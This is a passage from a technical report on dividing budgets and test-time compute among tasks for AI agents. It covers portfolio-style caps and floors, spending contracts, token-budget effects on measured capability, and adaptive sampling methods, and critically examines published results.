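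A worst-case rule is also not mainly meant to improve average performance. Dalmeyer and Gebbie summarise earlier work in which larger uncertainty sets did worse in the more likely scenarios but gave more reasonable results in extreme ones. The guarantee still covers only values inside the set. According to Ghahtarani and colleagues, Zymler and others argued in 2011 that a set of ordinary size may fail in a market crash, and added options that pay out when prices collapse. An agent could similarly reserve part of its budget for a method it knows will work.

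## When do limits set by hand improve an allocation?

A person can limit the share of the budget an agent gives each task, for example by ruling that no task may get more than 30%. In the agent's calculation, such a limit cannot raise the expected total, because the agent could choose the same split without it. But the calculation uses estimates, so the limited split may do better in reality.

This puzzle first arose in investing, where Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, explained why banning negative shares can reduce risk even when the truly best portfolio contains some. They studied the lowest-variance portfolio, which depends only on the covariance matrix. According to Meade and colleagues, they pointed out that 900 months of returns on 500 stocks provide fewer than four data points for each variance or covariance.

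### A limit as a change to the estimates

Let S be the estimated covariance matrix and c a cap on every share. The agent has to

minimise ½w′Sw subject to Σ wᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ c.

Giving option i slightly more raises this objective at the rate (Sw)ᵢ. Without limits, these rates would again be equal at the best split. With limits, they satisfy

(Sw)ᵢ = λ₀ + λᵢ − δᵢ,

where λ₀ is the common rate, λᵢ is positive only if option i's share is zero, and δᵢ is positive only if its share is at the cap.

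Take the ban on negative shares alone, and subtract λᵢ + λⱼ from the entry of S for each pair of options i and j. Call the result S̃. Multiplying by w gives

(S̃w)ᵢ = (Sw)ᵢ − λᵢ Σ wⱼ − Σ λⱼwⱼ.

The shares add up to 1, and every λⱼwⱼ is zero because λⱼ is positive only where wⱼ is zero. That leaves λ₀ for every option, so w is the lowest-variance portfolio for S̃ without any limit.

Suppose two options have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and an estimated correlation of 0.9. The lowest-variance portfolio has shares of 157% and −57%. A ban on negative shares changes these to 100% and 0%. An agent would get the same split without the ban if it lowered its estimates of the second option's variance from 4 to 2.4 and the covariance from 1.8 to 1, which reduces the correlation to 0.65.

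Caps work in the opposite direction, adding δᵢ + δⱼ to each entry. Jagannathan and Ma's formula should also subtract 2cΣδₖ from every entry, but they left this term out by mistake. *A Note on "Risk reduction in large portfolios"*, by Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang, restored it. The term doesn't affect the portfolio, because lowering all variances and covariances by the same amount favours no option. It does matter for a second result. When returns are normally distributed, S̃ makes the observed returns more probable than any other covariance matrix whose lowest-variance portfolio obeys the limits.

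A floor of zero and a cap on each option's share work like shrinkage because they bind on options with extreme estimates. An option whose share would turn negative usually has high estimated covariances with the others, and high estimates are more likely than low ones to be overestimates. An option that hits the cap usually has low estimated variance or covariances, which are more likely to be underestimates. Both limits in effect move these estimates back towards the middle. But the size of the correction depends on where the person set the limit, not on how noisy the data are, and the correction adds error if the extreme estimates were right.

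Jagannathan and Ma found that when negative shares are banned, the ordinary sample covariance matrix performs as well as estimates from factor models, shrinkage or daily data. This suggests that the ban and the better estimates correct much of the same error, so an agent that has already shrunk its estimates gains less from a limit.

Limits also change the values an agent acts on. In the mean-variance rule, capping an option has the same effect as lowering its estimated value by δᵢ, and banning negative shares has the same effect as raising an excluded option's estimated value by λᵢ. If two tasks have square-root returns and each is capped at 60%, the agent never acts as if one task were worth more than 1.22 times the other, whatever its estimates.

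### Limits on the whole list of shares

In *A Generalized Approach to Portfolio Optimization*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and colleagues (2007) placed limits on two *norms*, each a single number that measures how extreme the whole list of shares is.

The 1-norm is Σ|wᵢ|, which investors call gross exposure. If the shares add up to 1 and the 1-norm is at most d, negative shares can total at most (d − 1)/2. A limit of 1 therefore allows no negative shares, and a limit of 1.6 allows them to total up to 30% of the budget.

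Such a limit also stops errors in the covariance matrix from building up. If no entry is wrong by more than ε, the estimated variance of a portfolio is wrong by at most ε(Σ|wᵢ|)². With no negative shares, the maximum error is ε, however many options there are. This maximum is 137 times as large for the earlier portfolio of 635% and −535%. An agent that divides tokens already has this protection, because its shares can't be negative.

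The other limit applies to the sum of squared shares, Σwᵢ². Like the robust penalty on uneven shares, it moves the agent towards an equal split as it tightens. Minimising w′Sw under this limit is equivalent to minimising

w′Sw + νΣwᵢ² = w′(S + νI)w

for some ν, which adds the same amount to every variance. DeMiguel and colleagues show that this gives the same portfolios as one of Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage methods.

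A limit on the sum of squared shares is more flexible than a cap on each share. With ten tasks and a limit of 0.25, the agent can give four tasks 25% each, or give one task up to 47% if it spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. A 25% cap would allow only the first of these.

DeMiguel and colleagues chose their limits by cross-validation. They left out one of the past 120 months, built a portfolio from the others and recorded its return in the omitted month. They repeated this for every month and picked the limit that gave the lowest variance. They then tested the portfolios on later returns. The table shows the standard deviation of monthly returns, calculated from their variances.

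| Dataset | Limit on 1-norm | Limit on squared shares | Equal split | Mean-variance, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 industries | 3.7% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 10.4% |
| 48 industries | 3.5% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 61.7% |
| 25 groups of US stocks | 3.7% | 3.6% | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| 500 individual stocks | 2.7% | 2.6% | 4.1% | 7.9% |

The limited portfolios had an advantage here because they were built only for low variance, unlike the other two. Meade and colleagues report a broader result from the version published in 2009: limits on a norm often led to higher Sharpe ratios than shrinkage and other approaches. They also list a study by Polson and Tew, who beat the S&P 500 index using upper and lower limits on shares. But Polson and Tew also estimated risk from daily data, so the limits may not explain the improvement.

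An agent with records of past jobs could choose a cap by the same kind of cross-validation. With only a few jobs, though, a cap may look best just by chance.

### A cap when returns diminish

In the first section's example, estimates of 1.5 and 0.5 for two tasks with square-root returns led to a 90/10 split. A 60% cap changes the split to 60/40. The table shows how much return is lost under different caps if those estimates are wrong and if they are right.

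| Cap | Split | Loss if both tasks are worth 1 | Loss if they are worth 1.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90/10 | 10.6% | 0% |
| 75% | 75/25 | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 60% | 60/40 | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 50/50 | 0% | 10.6% |

The 60% cap improves results on average if the chance that the tasks are equally good is more than 42%, and the 75% cap does so if that chance is more than 24%. The looser cap has a lower threshold because the first few points of budget moved to the neglected task bring the largest gain if the estimates are wrong and the smallest loss if they are right.

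If the agent knows these probabilities, it can do better than any cap. With a 42% chance that both tasks are worth 1, their average values are 1.29 and 0.71, and the best split is 77/23. That yields 1.7% more on average than either the 60% cap or the uncapped split. A cap is useful when nobody knows how reliable the estimates are, or when the agent can't be trusted to correct them.

The agent can also calculate how much a cap appears to reduce the total. Noguer i Alonso states the general condition that, at the best split within the limits, any remaining estimated gain must equal the *shadow price* of a binding limit. The shadow price is the amount by which loosening that limit slightly would raise the estimated total. At the 60/40 split, the estimates give marginal returns of 0.97 and 0.40, so moving another 1% of the budget to the first task would appear to add about 0.006. If both tasks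 are really worth 1, the marginal returns are 0.65 and 0.79, and the same move would reduce the total. A high shadow price shows where better evidence would be most useful, but it isn't enough to determine whether the cap is too tight.

### A cap when returns are proportional

The case for a cap is weaker when twice the budget yields twice the return. Suppose two options have independent true values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent's estimates are equally noisy. Let g be the average true value of the option with the higher estimate. The other option then averages −g. If a cap of c applies, the agent expects

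cg − (1 − c)g = (2c − 1)g.

Since 2c − 1 is less than 1 for any cap c below 100%, the cap always lowers the expected return. This is true however noisy the estimates are, because the option with the higher estimate still has the higher expected return.

If the noise in the estimates has a standard deviation of s, the gain without a cap is g = 0.564/√(1 + s²). A 75% cap halves this gain at any level of noise, so the loss is smaller when the estimates are noisier. The cap lowers the gain by 0.28 when the estimates are perfect and by 0.09 when s is 3.

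A cap may still be worth that loss if the agent is risk-averse. With s = 3, the true value of the chosen option has a standard deviation of 0.95 given its estimate, and a 75/25 split reduces the standard deviation of the result to 0.75. If the agent penalises variance as in the mean-variance rule, the cap is better than putting everything into the leader when γ is above about 0.53. An agent that applies the mean-variance rule would divide the budget without a cap, so the cap mainly helps one that funds only the highest estimate.

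A cap can also raise the expected return when some estimates are noisier than others. In the earlier example, the estimates of 10 and 8 shrank to 6.0 and 7.4 because the first was much noisier. An agent that ignores the noise puts everything into the first option and gets 6.0 on average. Capping each option at 75% moves a quarter of the allocation to the second option and raises the average to 6.35. Shrinking the estimates would move all of it there and raise the average to 7.4.

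If the precisely measured option had the estimate of 10 instead, the corrected values would be 9.0 and 5.6, and the same cap would lower the expected value by 0.85. A person who knows which options the agent has barely tested should therefore cap only those.

A general cap does little when many options are poorly measured, because the money it frees often goes to another overestimated option. In the example with one exact box of 50 coins and nine unreliable boxes of 45, a 50% cap sends half the budget to the box with the second-highest label, but the exact box is among the top two in only about 27% of draws.

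### Caps, floors and a minimum number of options

A cap on each option's share protects the agent when it overestimates an option, and a floor, or minimum share, protects it when it underestimates one. With two options, a 60% cap is the same rule as a 40% floor, but with more options, caps and floors can have very different effects.

Suppose an agent divides a budget among three tasks with square-root returns, each worth 1. If it overestimates one task's value threefold, that task gets 82% of the budget and the others get 9% each. If it instead underestimates one threefold, that task gets 5% and the others get 47% each.

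| Limit | Loss when one task is overestimated | Loss when one task is underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| 50% cap | 1.4% | 7.3% |
| 20% floor | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| At least two tasks funded | 13.0% | 7.3% |

The cap has no effect in the second case, since no task would get more than half the budget anyway. The floor helps in both cases because reserving 20% for each task also limits each task to 60%. If the agent's estimates are right, the cap causes a loss of 5.9% in the first case and none in the second, while the floor causes losses of 3.0% and 2.7%.

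Requiring a minimum number of funded tasks has no effect here because the agent already funds all three. Even when the agent would otherwise fund too few, it can meet the requirement with token amounts, such as 98/1/1. The requirement works better for all-or-nothing choices in which every funded option costs the same. In an example with four options and returns proportional to spending, where true values and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, funding only the option with the highest estimate gains 0.73 over a random choice. Splitting the budget between the top two gains only 0.47 but reduces the standard deviation of the result from 0.71 to 0.5.

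Floors, unlike caps, also keep results coming in from options that started badly, which counters the hot stove effect described earlier. But they take up more of the budget as the number of options grows. A 2% floor on 40 tasks uses 80% of the budget, and if most of the tasks are poor, most of that share is wasted. A floor also achieves nothing if it is below the minimum a task needs to produce any result. A person might do better to fund a few neglected tasks properly in each round and rotate among them.

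### Spending limits on agents

Developers of AI agents more often limit a run's total spending than the shares of a budget discussed so far. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, cite a system of four agents in which two kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, running up a bill of $47,000. They propose that every agent work under a written contract that specifies its inputs, expected output, permitted tools, resource limits, time limit, success criteria and stopping conditions. The run ends as soon as it reaches its limit on tokens, calls, web searches or money.

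When several agents share a budget, their contracts must not add up to more than the total. A coordinator holds back about 10% to 15% as a reserve. It divides the rest equally if it can't tell how hard the tasks are, or in proportion to their estimated difficulty if it can. It may also let agents request what they need, but cap each request so that none claims too much. Unspent tokens return to a common pool, which reduces the harm from a poor initial split.

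These limits can't stop a single call that uses too many tokens, because the system counts a call's tokens only after the call ends. In one of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system halted it.

Their main experiment used 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. With a contract, the pair could use at most 50,000 tokens, three rounds and six model calls, and their prompts included how much they had used so far. Without a contract, they had up to six rounds and no token limit.

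| Average per problem | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Ye and Tan emphasise the 90% cut in tokens and the 525-fold reduction in variance. The token limit can't have caused either, because the mean and variance they report imply that no run under a contract used more than about 30,000 of the 50,000 tokens allowed. The savings must have come from the limits on rounds and calls, the prompts, or both. Calls fell by half and tokens per call by 80%, which could be because the agents wrote less or because shorter exchanges left them less text to reread.

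The contracts also reduced the number of problems solved from 42 to 37 out of 70. Ye and Tan note that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about 2. Whether the contracts are worthwhile depends on what else the agents could do with the tokens. Without contracts, they used about 2.2 million more tokens to solve five more problems, or roughly 436,000 per extra problem. An agent with a long queue of similar problems should accept the limits, because under a contract it solves a problem for about every 6,500 tokens. An agent with only these 70 problems should work without the limits if each extra solution is worth more than 436,000 tokens.

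In Ye and Tan's other tests, the clearest benefit of contracts was avoiding rare, severe failures. Three agents wrote research reports on 50 topics, and the variance of the reports' quality was 26.7 times lower with contracts, but only 1.4 times lower if one failed report is left out. In 24 tests of crisis communication, one agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it. A loose limit would be enough to stop runs like these, and would seldom interrupt a run that was going well.

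### Limits that distort the estimates

A spending cap can also bias the value estimates an agent uses later. If a task needs more tokens than the cap allows, every trial fails, and repeating the trial under the same cap only makes the agent more confident in an estimate that is too low.

*More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures how large this effect can be. Researchers there ran models on cybersecurity tasks at many token budgets and estimated each model's *80% time horizon*, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model completes it 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher cap also made the trend in time horizons for models released over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models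 gain more from additional tokens. A cap that suited last year's model may therefore be too tight for its successor.

Caps affect the longest tasks first. Across cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens used in any successful run increased with the time a person would need for the task. On one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. An agent that compares tasks under the same cap will therefore tend to undervalue the long ones.

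An equal cap can also leave budget unused that a long task needs. Suppose an agent has 100 million tokens for eleven tasks. Ten need 2 million each and one needs 30 million. If each task may use at most an eleventh of the budget, about 9 million, the agent completes the ten short tasks, uses 9 million on the long one without finishing it, and leaves 71 million unspent. Returning unspent tokens to a common pool, as Ye and Tan propose, would let the agent finish all eleven.

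More tokens don't help with every kind of task. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A tight cap does little harm on tasks where the agent can't check its work.

Even when more tokens help, a higher cap may use too many tokens for each extra success. About 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more, some of them only near 50 million. Suppose the model cannot solve another 30% at any budget. For every 100 tasks, raising the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens would then solve eight more tasks but add 1.2 billion tokens of failed work. Including the tokens used on those eight, each additional success would take between 150 million and 190 million tokens. If the agent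 could recognise early which tasks it cannot solve, it could raise the cap only for the others and save most of those tokens.

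## Do adaptive methods for allocating compute beat an equal split?

In published tests, adaptive methods usually beat an equal split of the same budget. They try to identify, before the budget runs out, which questions or steps will benefit from more computation. But much of the gain comes from stopping work on questions that a checker has confirmed as solved, which doesn't require estimating difficulty.

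The approach goes back to Snell and colleagues, who in 2024 grouped questions by difficulty and chose the best way to use test-time compute for each group, at equal budgets. According to *Give Up to Get More*, they acknowledged that they had left out the compute needed to determine each question's difficulty.

### Why difficulty is a poor guide

Suppose each sample solves a question with probability p, the samples are independent, and a perfect checker recognises a correct answer. After k samples the question is still unsolved with probability (1 − p)^k, so sample k + 1 raises the chance of solving it by

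p(1 − p)^k.

| Success chance per sample (p) | 1st sample | 2nd | 4th | 8th | 16th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0097 | 0.0093 | 0.0086 |

More samples add little on an easy question, which is almost certainly solved already, or on a hard one, where each sample will almost certainly fail. After k samples, the next one helps most on a question with a success rate of p = 1/(k + 1), so a fourth sample helps most when the success rate is 25%.

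Suppose an agent has 12 samples for these three questions:

| Rule | Samples for p = 0.9, 0.3, 0.01 | Expected number solved |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 4, 4, 4 | 1.80 |
| In proportion to the failure rate, 1 − p | 1, 5, 6 | 1.79 |
| Best split fixed in advance | 2, 10, 0 | 1.96 |
| Take turns, drop each question once solved | varies | 1.96 |
| Highest p first, drop each question once solved | varies | 2.05 |

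Giving harder questions more samples does no better than an equal split here, even though the allocation uses the true success rates. The best fixed split gives the hardest question no samples. With a budget of 300 samples, though, the best split would give the hardest question 278 and the other two 4 and 18, so favouring the hardest question is right once the budget is large enough.

The last two rows show what the agent gains by using the checker as it goes. Taking turns matches the best fixed split without requiring any estimates. Knowing the true success rates adds only about 0.1 more.

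Many published rules nevertheless give the hardest questions the most attempts, without reducing the number for hopeless ones. In *Give Up to Get More*, Jinhyung Bae surveyed 221 papers on uneven allocation and found at least 13 with such a rule. The count is approximate because language models did much of the screening.

Bae tested such rules by replaying stored answers, mostly from collections with 10,000 samples per question. Bae gave each rule the true success rates and an average of 16 attempts per question, fixed in advance. The strongest rule gives each question enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. Without the cap, that would be 2, 9 and 299 attempts for the three questions above. The table shows the gains of two of the rules over an equal split, as a share of the best possible gain.

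| Problems and model | Average success rate | Best possible gain (points) | Share achieved by the 95% rule | Share achieved by allocating in proportion to 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 | 0% | −1% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 | 2% | 2% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 | 13% | 6% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 | 50% | 40% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 | 74% | 61% |

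Both rules work when the model solves a good share of the problems. When it fails most of them, nearly every question reaches the cap under the 95% rule, so the rule becomes an equal split. A third rule, which sorts questions into three tiers and gives the hardest tier the most compute, did worse than the equal split on most of the hard sets.

The gain over an equal split depends on the budget relative to the difficulty. The 95% rule achieved at least half of the possible gain when the average number of attempts times the average success rate was 4 or more, and at most 13% when that product was 1.5 or less. Bae has no data between those values, where many of the surveyed papers' harder tests lie.

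### Stopping when a question is solved

The bandit method in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* estimates difficulty while it samples. In each round, it draws and scores one new answer to every open question. If the score reaches a threshold, the method closes the question and spends the rest of the budget on the others. With a perfect checker, this means sampling the unsolved questions in turn. Two refinements, one based on upper-confidence bonuses and one on the distance to the threshold, behaved identically to the basic version when answers were scored against the correct ones.

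The main baseline splits compute equally across questions and keeps sampling a question after it has been solved. The researchers measured coverage (the share of questions with at least one correct sample) and accuracy (the share for which the system submits a correct answer).

| Test and model | Gain in coverage (points) | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | 10.7 | 2.5 |
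| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| AIME25, Qwen3-4B | 10.8 | 3.3 |

The accuracy gains are mostly much smaller because the system still has to pick the correct answer out of its samples, and a noisy scorer may pick a wrong one, as in the beam-search tests described earlier. The two measures are the same on a set of 479 questions about code, where the correct answers served as the checker. The gains quoted for three models on that set ranged from 6.5 to 10.0 points.

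The budget comparison is fair because the bandit method and the equal split draw the same number of samples and call the scorer equally often, and the samples used to estimate difficulty count towards the total. The bandit method also beat the equal split when the researchers counted tokens instead of samples.

The coverage gains on MATH-500 with the Llama models are too large to be noise. With 500 questions and four runs, the standard error of a difference is at most 1.6 points, so Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy gain of 1.4 points could be chance. Gemini's gain of 3.4 points is less likely to be chance, because its accuracy was already around 93% and varies less at that level. AIME25 has only 30 questions, so its accuracy gain is one more correct answer. The figures also come from budgets where the gap was large, so they somewhat overstate the benefit.

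A theorem in the same paper shows why taking turns can save so many samples. To solve every question, taking turns needs on the order of Σ 1/pᵢ samples, where pᵢ is the success rate on question i, while an equal split needs the number of questions divided by the lowest success rate. For 100 questions with success rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, taking turns solves them all after 519 samples on average. An equal split of 10,000 samples would still leave the hardest question unsolved 37% of the time.

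Taking turns is less useful when the model can't solve many of the questions, because those questions stay open and keep using up budget. On the MATH-500 questions that the model had failed 16 times, the basic method did poorly. A variant that favours questions with varied answers did better. The model's answers to unsolvable questions were often incomplete or badly formatted and varied little, while solvable questions drew a wider range of proper answers. This variant does use an estimate, but it gets that estimate from samples it has already drawn.

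### What earlier runs add

When a checker is available, the fair baseline is to take turns among the questions. Bae compared this with three exploration rules, including Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence rule, in eighteen combinations of problems and budgets. When the rules started with the same prior for every question, none beat taking turns by more than 0.3 points, because they had nothing to distinguish one untried question from another.

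Bae then gave the rules a prior based on how often a related model had solved each question. Pythia-1.4B solved 14% of the MATH problems when it cycled through them in turn, with an average of 16 attempts per problem. With Thompson sampling and a prior from Pythia-6.9B's records, it solved about 27%. Gains on other hard sets were smaller, such as 4.0 points on CodeContests and 2.1 points on formal proofs. Adding the records changed the results much more than switching among the three rules did.

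Bae added noise to the records to test how accurate they had to be. The table shows the effect on Thompson sampling with Pythia-1.4B. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the records ranked the questions perfectly by difficulty.

| Rank correlation between records and true success rates | Gain over taking turns (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | +12.2 |
| 0.67 | +4.2 |
| 0.50 | +1.9 |
| 0.42 | +0.6 |
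| 0.29 | −0.8 |

The gain shrinks smoothly as the estimates' correlation with success rates falls, and it disappears at a correlation between 0.3 and 0.4. For weak models, estimates that take little compute rarely do better than that. Gemini and Claude rated the difficulty of the problems from their text, and their ratings correlated at only 0.36 to 0.40 with the Pythia models' success rates. Using these ratings as a prior added at most 1.7 points.

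An adaptive method can lose its advantage and do worse than an equal split when the compute used for its estimates counts against the budget. When Bae used part of the budget for 16 samples per question from a smaller model, the result was 1.7 to 4.2 points worse than taking turns. The smaller model also failed almost every hard question, so its samples revealed little. The related model's records, which come from thousands of stored samples per problem, were not counted against the budget. That is reasonable for a company that tests each new model on the same questions anyway, but an agent facing new questions has no such records.

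Even good records can reduce the number of questions solved when most questions are easy. In a new test with Qwen models, taking turns solved 91.0% of 200 difficult mathematics problems. Thompson sampling with records from a larger model solved 4.2 percentage points fewer, and the upper-confidence rule 10.9 points fewer, although the records had a correlation of 0.77 with the true success rates. Nearly all the remaining gain was in a few hard questions, and the records led both methods to make fewer attempts at them.

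Bae reduced these losses by mixing the records with the common prior, which works like shrinkage. Choosing the weight by cross-validation cut one loss from 1.7 points to 0.5 and eliminated another of 4.1 points, but it also cut a gain on a harder case from 2.9 points to 1.6. A fixed weight of 75% on the records did better in both cases, but Bae chose it after seeing the results.

The large gains are much larger than the variation between replays, and a gain of 12.5 points on the 128 MATH problems means 16 more solved. But all the replays use the same problems, and the models are small and mostly old, so gains on current models may differ in size.

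The checker also has to be reliable. If it accepts 5% of incorrect answers, a hopeless question has a 56% chance of being closed with a wrong answer within 16 attempts. Taking turns then uses fewer attempts on hopeless questions without any record-keeping, so Thompson sampling's advantage for Pythia-1.4B falls from 11.1 points to 0.6. If the checker rejects 20% of correct answers, the advantage doesn't shrink. Most of the learned scorers Bae tried on hard problems barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

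### Dividing compute among the steps of a task

An agent working through a long task usually can't check each step, so it needs another way to tell where more computation would help. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, used disagreement among the agent's own proposals. Before each click or entry on a website, the model proposes N actions, and a second call groups the equivalent ones. The simplest rule uses the same N at every step and takes the most common action.

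| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite: success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web: success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On the second benchmark, spending 21 times as many tokens lowered the success rate by a third. Lee and colleagues suspect that similar actions worded differently split the vote. The drop, measured in a single run of 300 tasks, is about 2.4 times its standard error. The gain on WebArena-Lite from using ten proposals instead of one is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

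Lee and colleagues also tried an arbiter, an extra model call that reads the proposals and chooses one. It helped on average but sometimes overruled a correct majority. Their method, CATTS, therefore calls the arbiter only when the votes are divided. It measures this by the gap between the two most popular actions, or by the entropy

H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ,

where pₐ is the share of votes for action a. If ten proposals split 9 to 1, the gap is 0.8 and the entropy is 0.33, so the agent follows the majority. If they split 4, 3 and 3, the gap is 0.1 and the entropy is 1.09, and the arbiter decides.

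Lee and colleagues report gains of up to 11.8% over majority voting, with fewer tokens than uniform scaling. In an earlier abstract, they put the saving at up to 2.3 times fewer tokens. The method estimates uncertainty from votes that are a by-product of proposals the agent has already generated, and the token counts include every model call, including those that produced the proposals.

However, majority voting is a weak baseline. On Online-Mind2Web, it does worse than taking the model's first proposal. Calling an arbiter ten times at every step, with no adaptive allocation, scored 30.7% using 2.1 million tokens, while majority voting over ten proposals scored 17.9% using 1.7 million. A gain over majority voting therefore reflects both the use of an arbiter and the choice of when to call it.

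Votes were more divided on failed tasks than on successful ones, but this shows only that disagreement is a sign of difficulty. Proposals that share a mistake will agree, and an arbiter may do no better than the majority on a step beyond the model's ability.

### Search agents with two budgets

The value tree in *Spend Less, Reason Better* spreads its two budgets, for tool calls and tokens, over several lines of reasoning. After each step, the same language model acts as a critic and scores how much progress the step made. Adding that score to the value of the previous state gives the new state's value, V. The agent then chooses which state to extend next, with probability proportional to

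V^(1/r),

where r is the remaining fraction of whichever budget is closer to running out. With the full budget left, states valued at 0.8 and 0.4 have selection chances of 67% and 33%. With a quarter left, the exponent is 4 and the chances are 94% and 6%. The search is therefore broad at first and concentrates on the leading line as the budget runs out.

The baseline runs complete attempts in parallel until it has used the same budget and takes the most common answer. Using the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B on four sets of questions that require several searches, the tree matched the correct answer 33.8% of the time with five tool calls. Parallel attempts managed 19.4% with five calls and 33.4% with twenty. An ablation with ten calls shows where the gain comes from:

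| Version | Average exact matches |
|---|---|
| Parallel attempts | 26.8% |
| Tree, next state chosen at random | 21.5% |
| Tree with the critic's values | 30.9% |
| Tree with values and remaining budget | 38.8% |

Choosing at random is the closest equivalent to an equal split among the branches, and it does worse than not branching. Using the critic's values adds 9.4 points, and adjusting to the remaining budget adds another 7.9.

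At the smallest budget, part of the advantage may arise because the tree method forces an answer from its best unfinished path when the budget is nearly gone, while the baseline counts only attempts that reach an answer. The compute formula counts the tokens generated for each step but has no separate term for the critic, so it is unclear whether the critic's estimates counted toward the budget. The results also lack standard errors, so 33.8% and 33.4% are best treated as a tie.

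Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, built a controller on a similar tree. At each point it can search, break the question into parts, or answer. It scores each action by

(expected progress + signals from the structure of the question − budget penalty) / cost,

and fixed rules then block some choices, such as answering too early. Fang and colleagues call this score a value of information, but it is a hand-built approximation. It doesn't calculate how evidence would change later decisions, as the knowledge gradient does.

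They compared it with four other methods, including the value tree, on four question sets at four budgets, from one tool call and 100 tokens to three calls and 500 tokens. With the model Qwen3-32B, the controller had the best F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, in 7 of the 16 combinations of question set and budget, and tied for best in two more. The controller beat the value tree in 15 of the 16. With the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the results were mixed, and other methods often scored higher at the higher budgets.

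Every method had the same two limits, and any answer that exceeded either one counted as a failure. This strict rule favours a controller designed for hard limits over methods that may overshoot slightly. The four other methods did not include an equal split, so the results can't show whether the controller beats one.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. The controller's F1 scores were 15% to 40% higher than the value tree's in a test of its components at one budget, but only 6% to 18% higher in another comparison. In the first test, removing any one of four components lowered the average score to roughly the value tree's level. The components may depend heavily on each other, or the full version may have benefited from tuning its fixed coefficients together.

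A larger budget didn't always help. On the Bamboogle question set, the controller's F1 score fell from 0.60 with two calls and 300 tokens to 0.56 with three calls and 500 tokens.

### When the estimates are wrong

*On Time, Within Budget* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied workflows of dependent subtasks with a spending limit and a deadline. For each ready subtask, the planner chooses a model and launches 1, 4, 16 or 64 samples in parallel. It uses estimated success rates and answer lengths to simulate the rest of the workflow under many possible choices, then takes the choice that most often finishes in time. It plans again after seeing which subtasks succeeded.

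The planner finished more workflows than an equal split of the money among subtasks at every budget tested, from $0.05 to $20. It also beat a rule that retries each subtask with a fixed number of samples. Both baselines had the same limits. Wang and colleagues reported each baseline's best result across the available models, which gives the baselines a slight advantage.

But the planner's estimates were unusually good, and making them didn't count against its budget. They came from 512 stored runs of every model on every subtask, and the test drew its outcomes from the same runs. An agent starting a new workflow would know much less about its subtasks.

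Wang and colleagues bound the loss from worse estimates. Suppose errors in the estimated success rates and lengths change any plan's completion probability by at most β, and the limited number of simulations adds an error of at most ε. The plan that looks best then has a completion probability at most 2β + 2ε below that of the best plan considered. The errors are doubled for the same reason as in the earlier section on accuracy.

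This guarantee is weak in practice. With 144 plans and 64 simulations of each, ε is 0.26 at 95% confidence, so simulation error alone could cause a loss of 52 percentage points. If each subtask's estimated chance of success is off by up to 0.05, and the workflow has five rounds with two subtasks in each, β may be as high as 0.5, which makes the bound too loose to rule out any result.

The actual losses were far smaller. Wang and colleagues added random errors to the success rates that the planner saw but left the true outcomes unchanged. These errors were typically as large as those an agent would make if it estimated a subtask's 50% success rate from about 25, 6 or 3 attempts.

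| Typical error in success rates | Equivalent number of tries | Fall in completion probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.7 to 2.5, depending on the deadline |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.7 to 4.1 |
| 0.3 | 3 | up to 6.0 |

Large errors in the lengths did little harm. Even the smallest errors had a standard deviation three times the length of the longest recorded answer. After the researchers cut off impossible values, most lengths were either almost zero or the maximum for that subtask and model. The average for each subtask and model pair was then about half its maximum, so the planner could probably still tell expensive choices from cheap ones.

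These tests compare the planner with itself, so they don't show whether it would still beat the equal split with poor estimates. Bae's test does compare against a simple baseline, and noisy enough estimates erased the gain. The planner also never revises its estimated success rates during a run. If a subtask fails ten times in a row, the planner updates the remaining money and time but uses the same chance of success for the next try.

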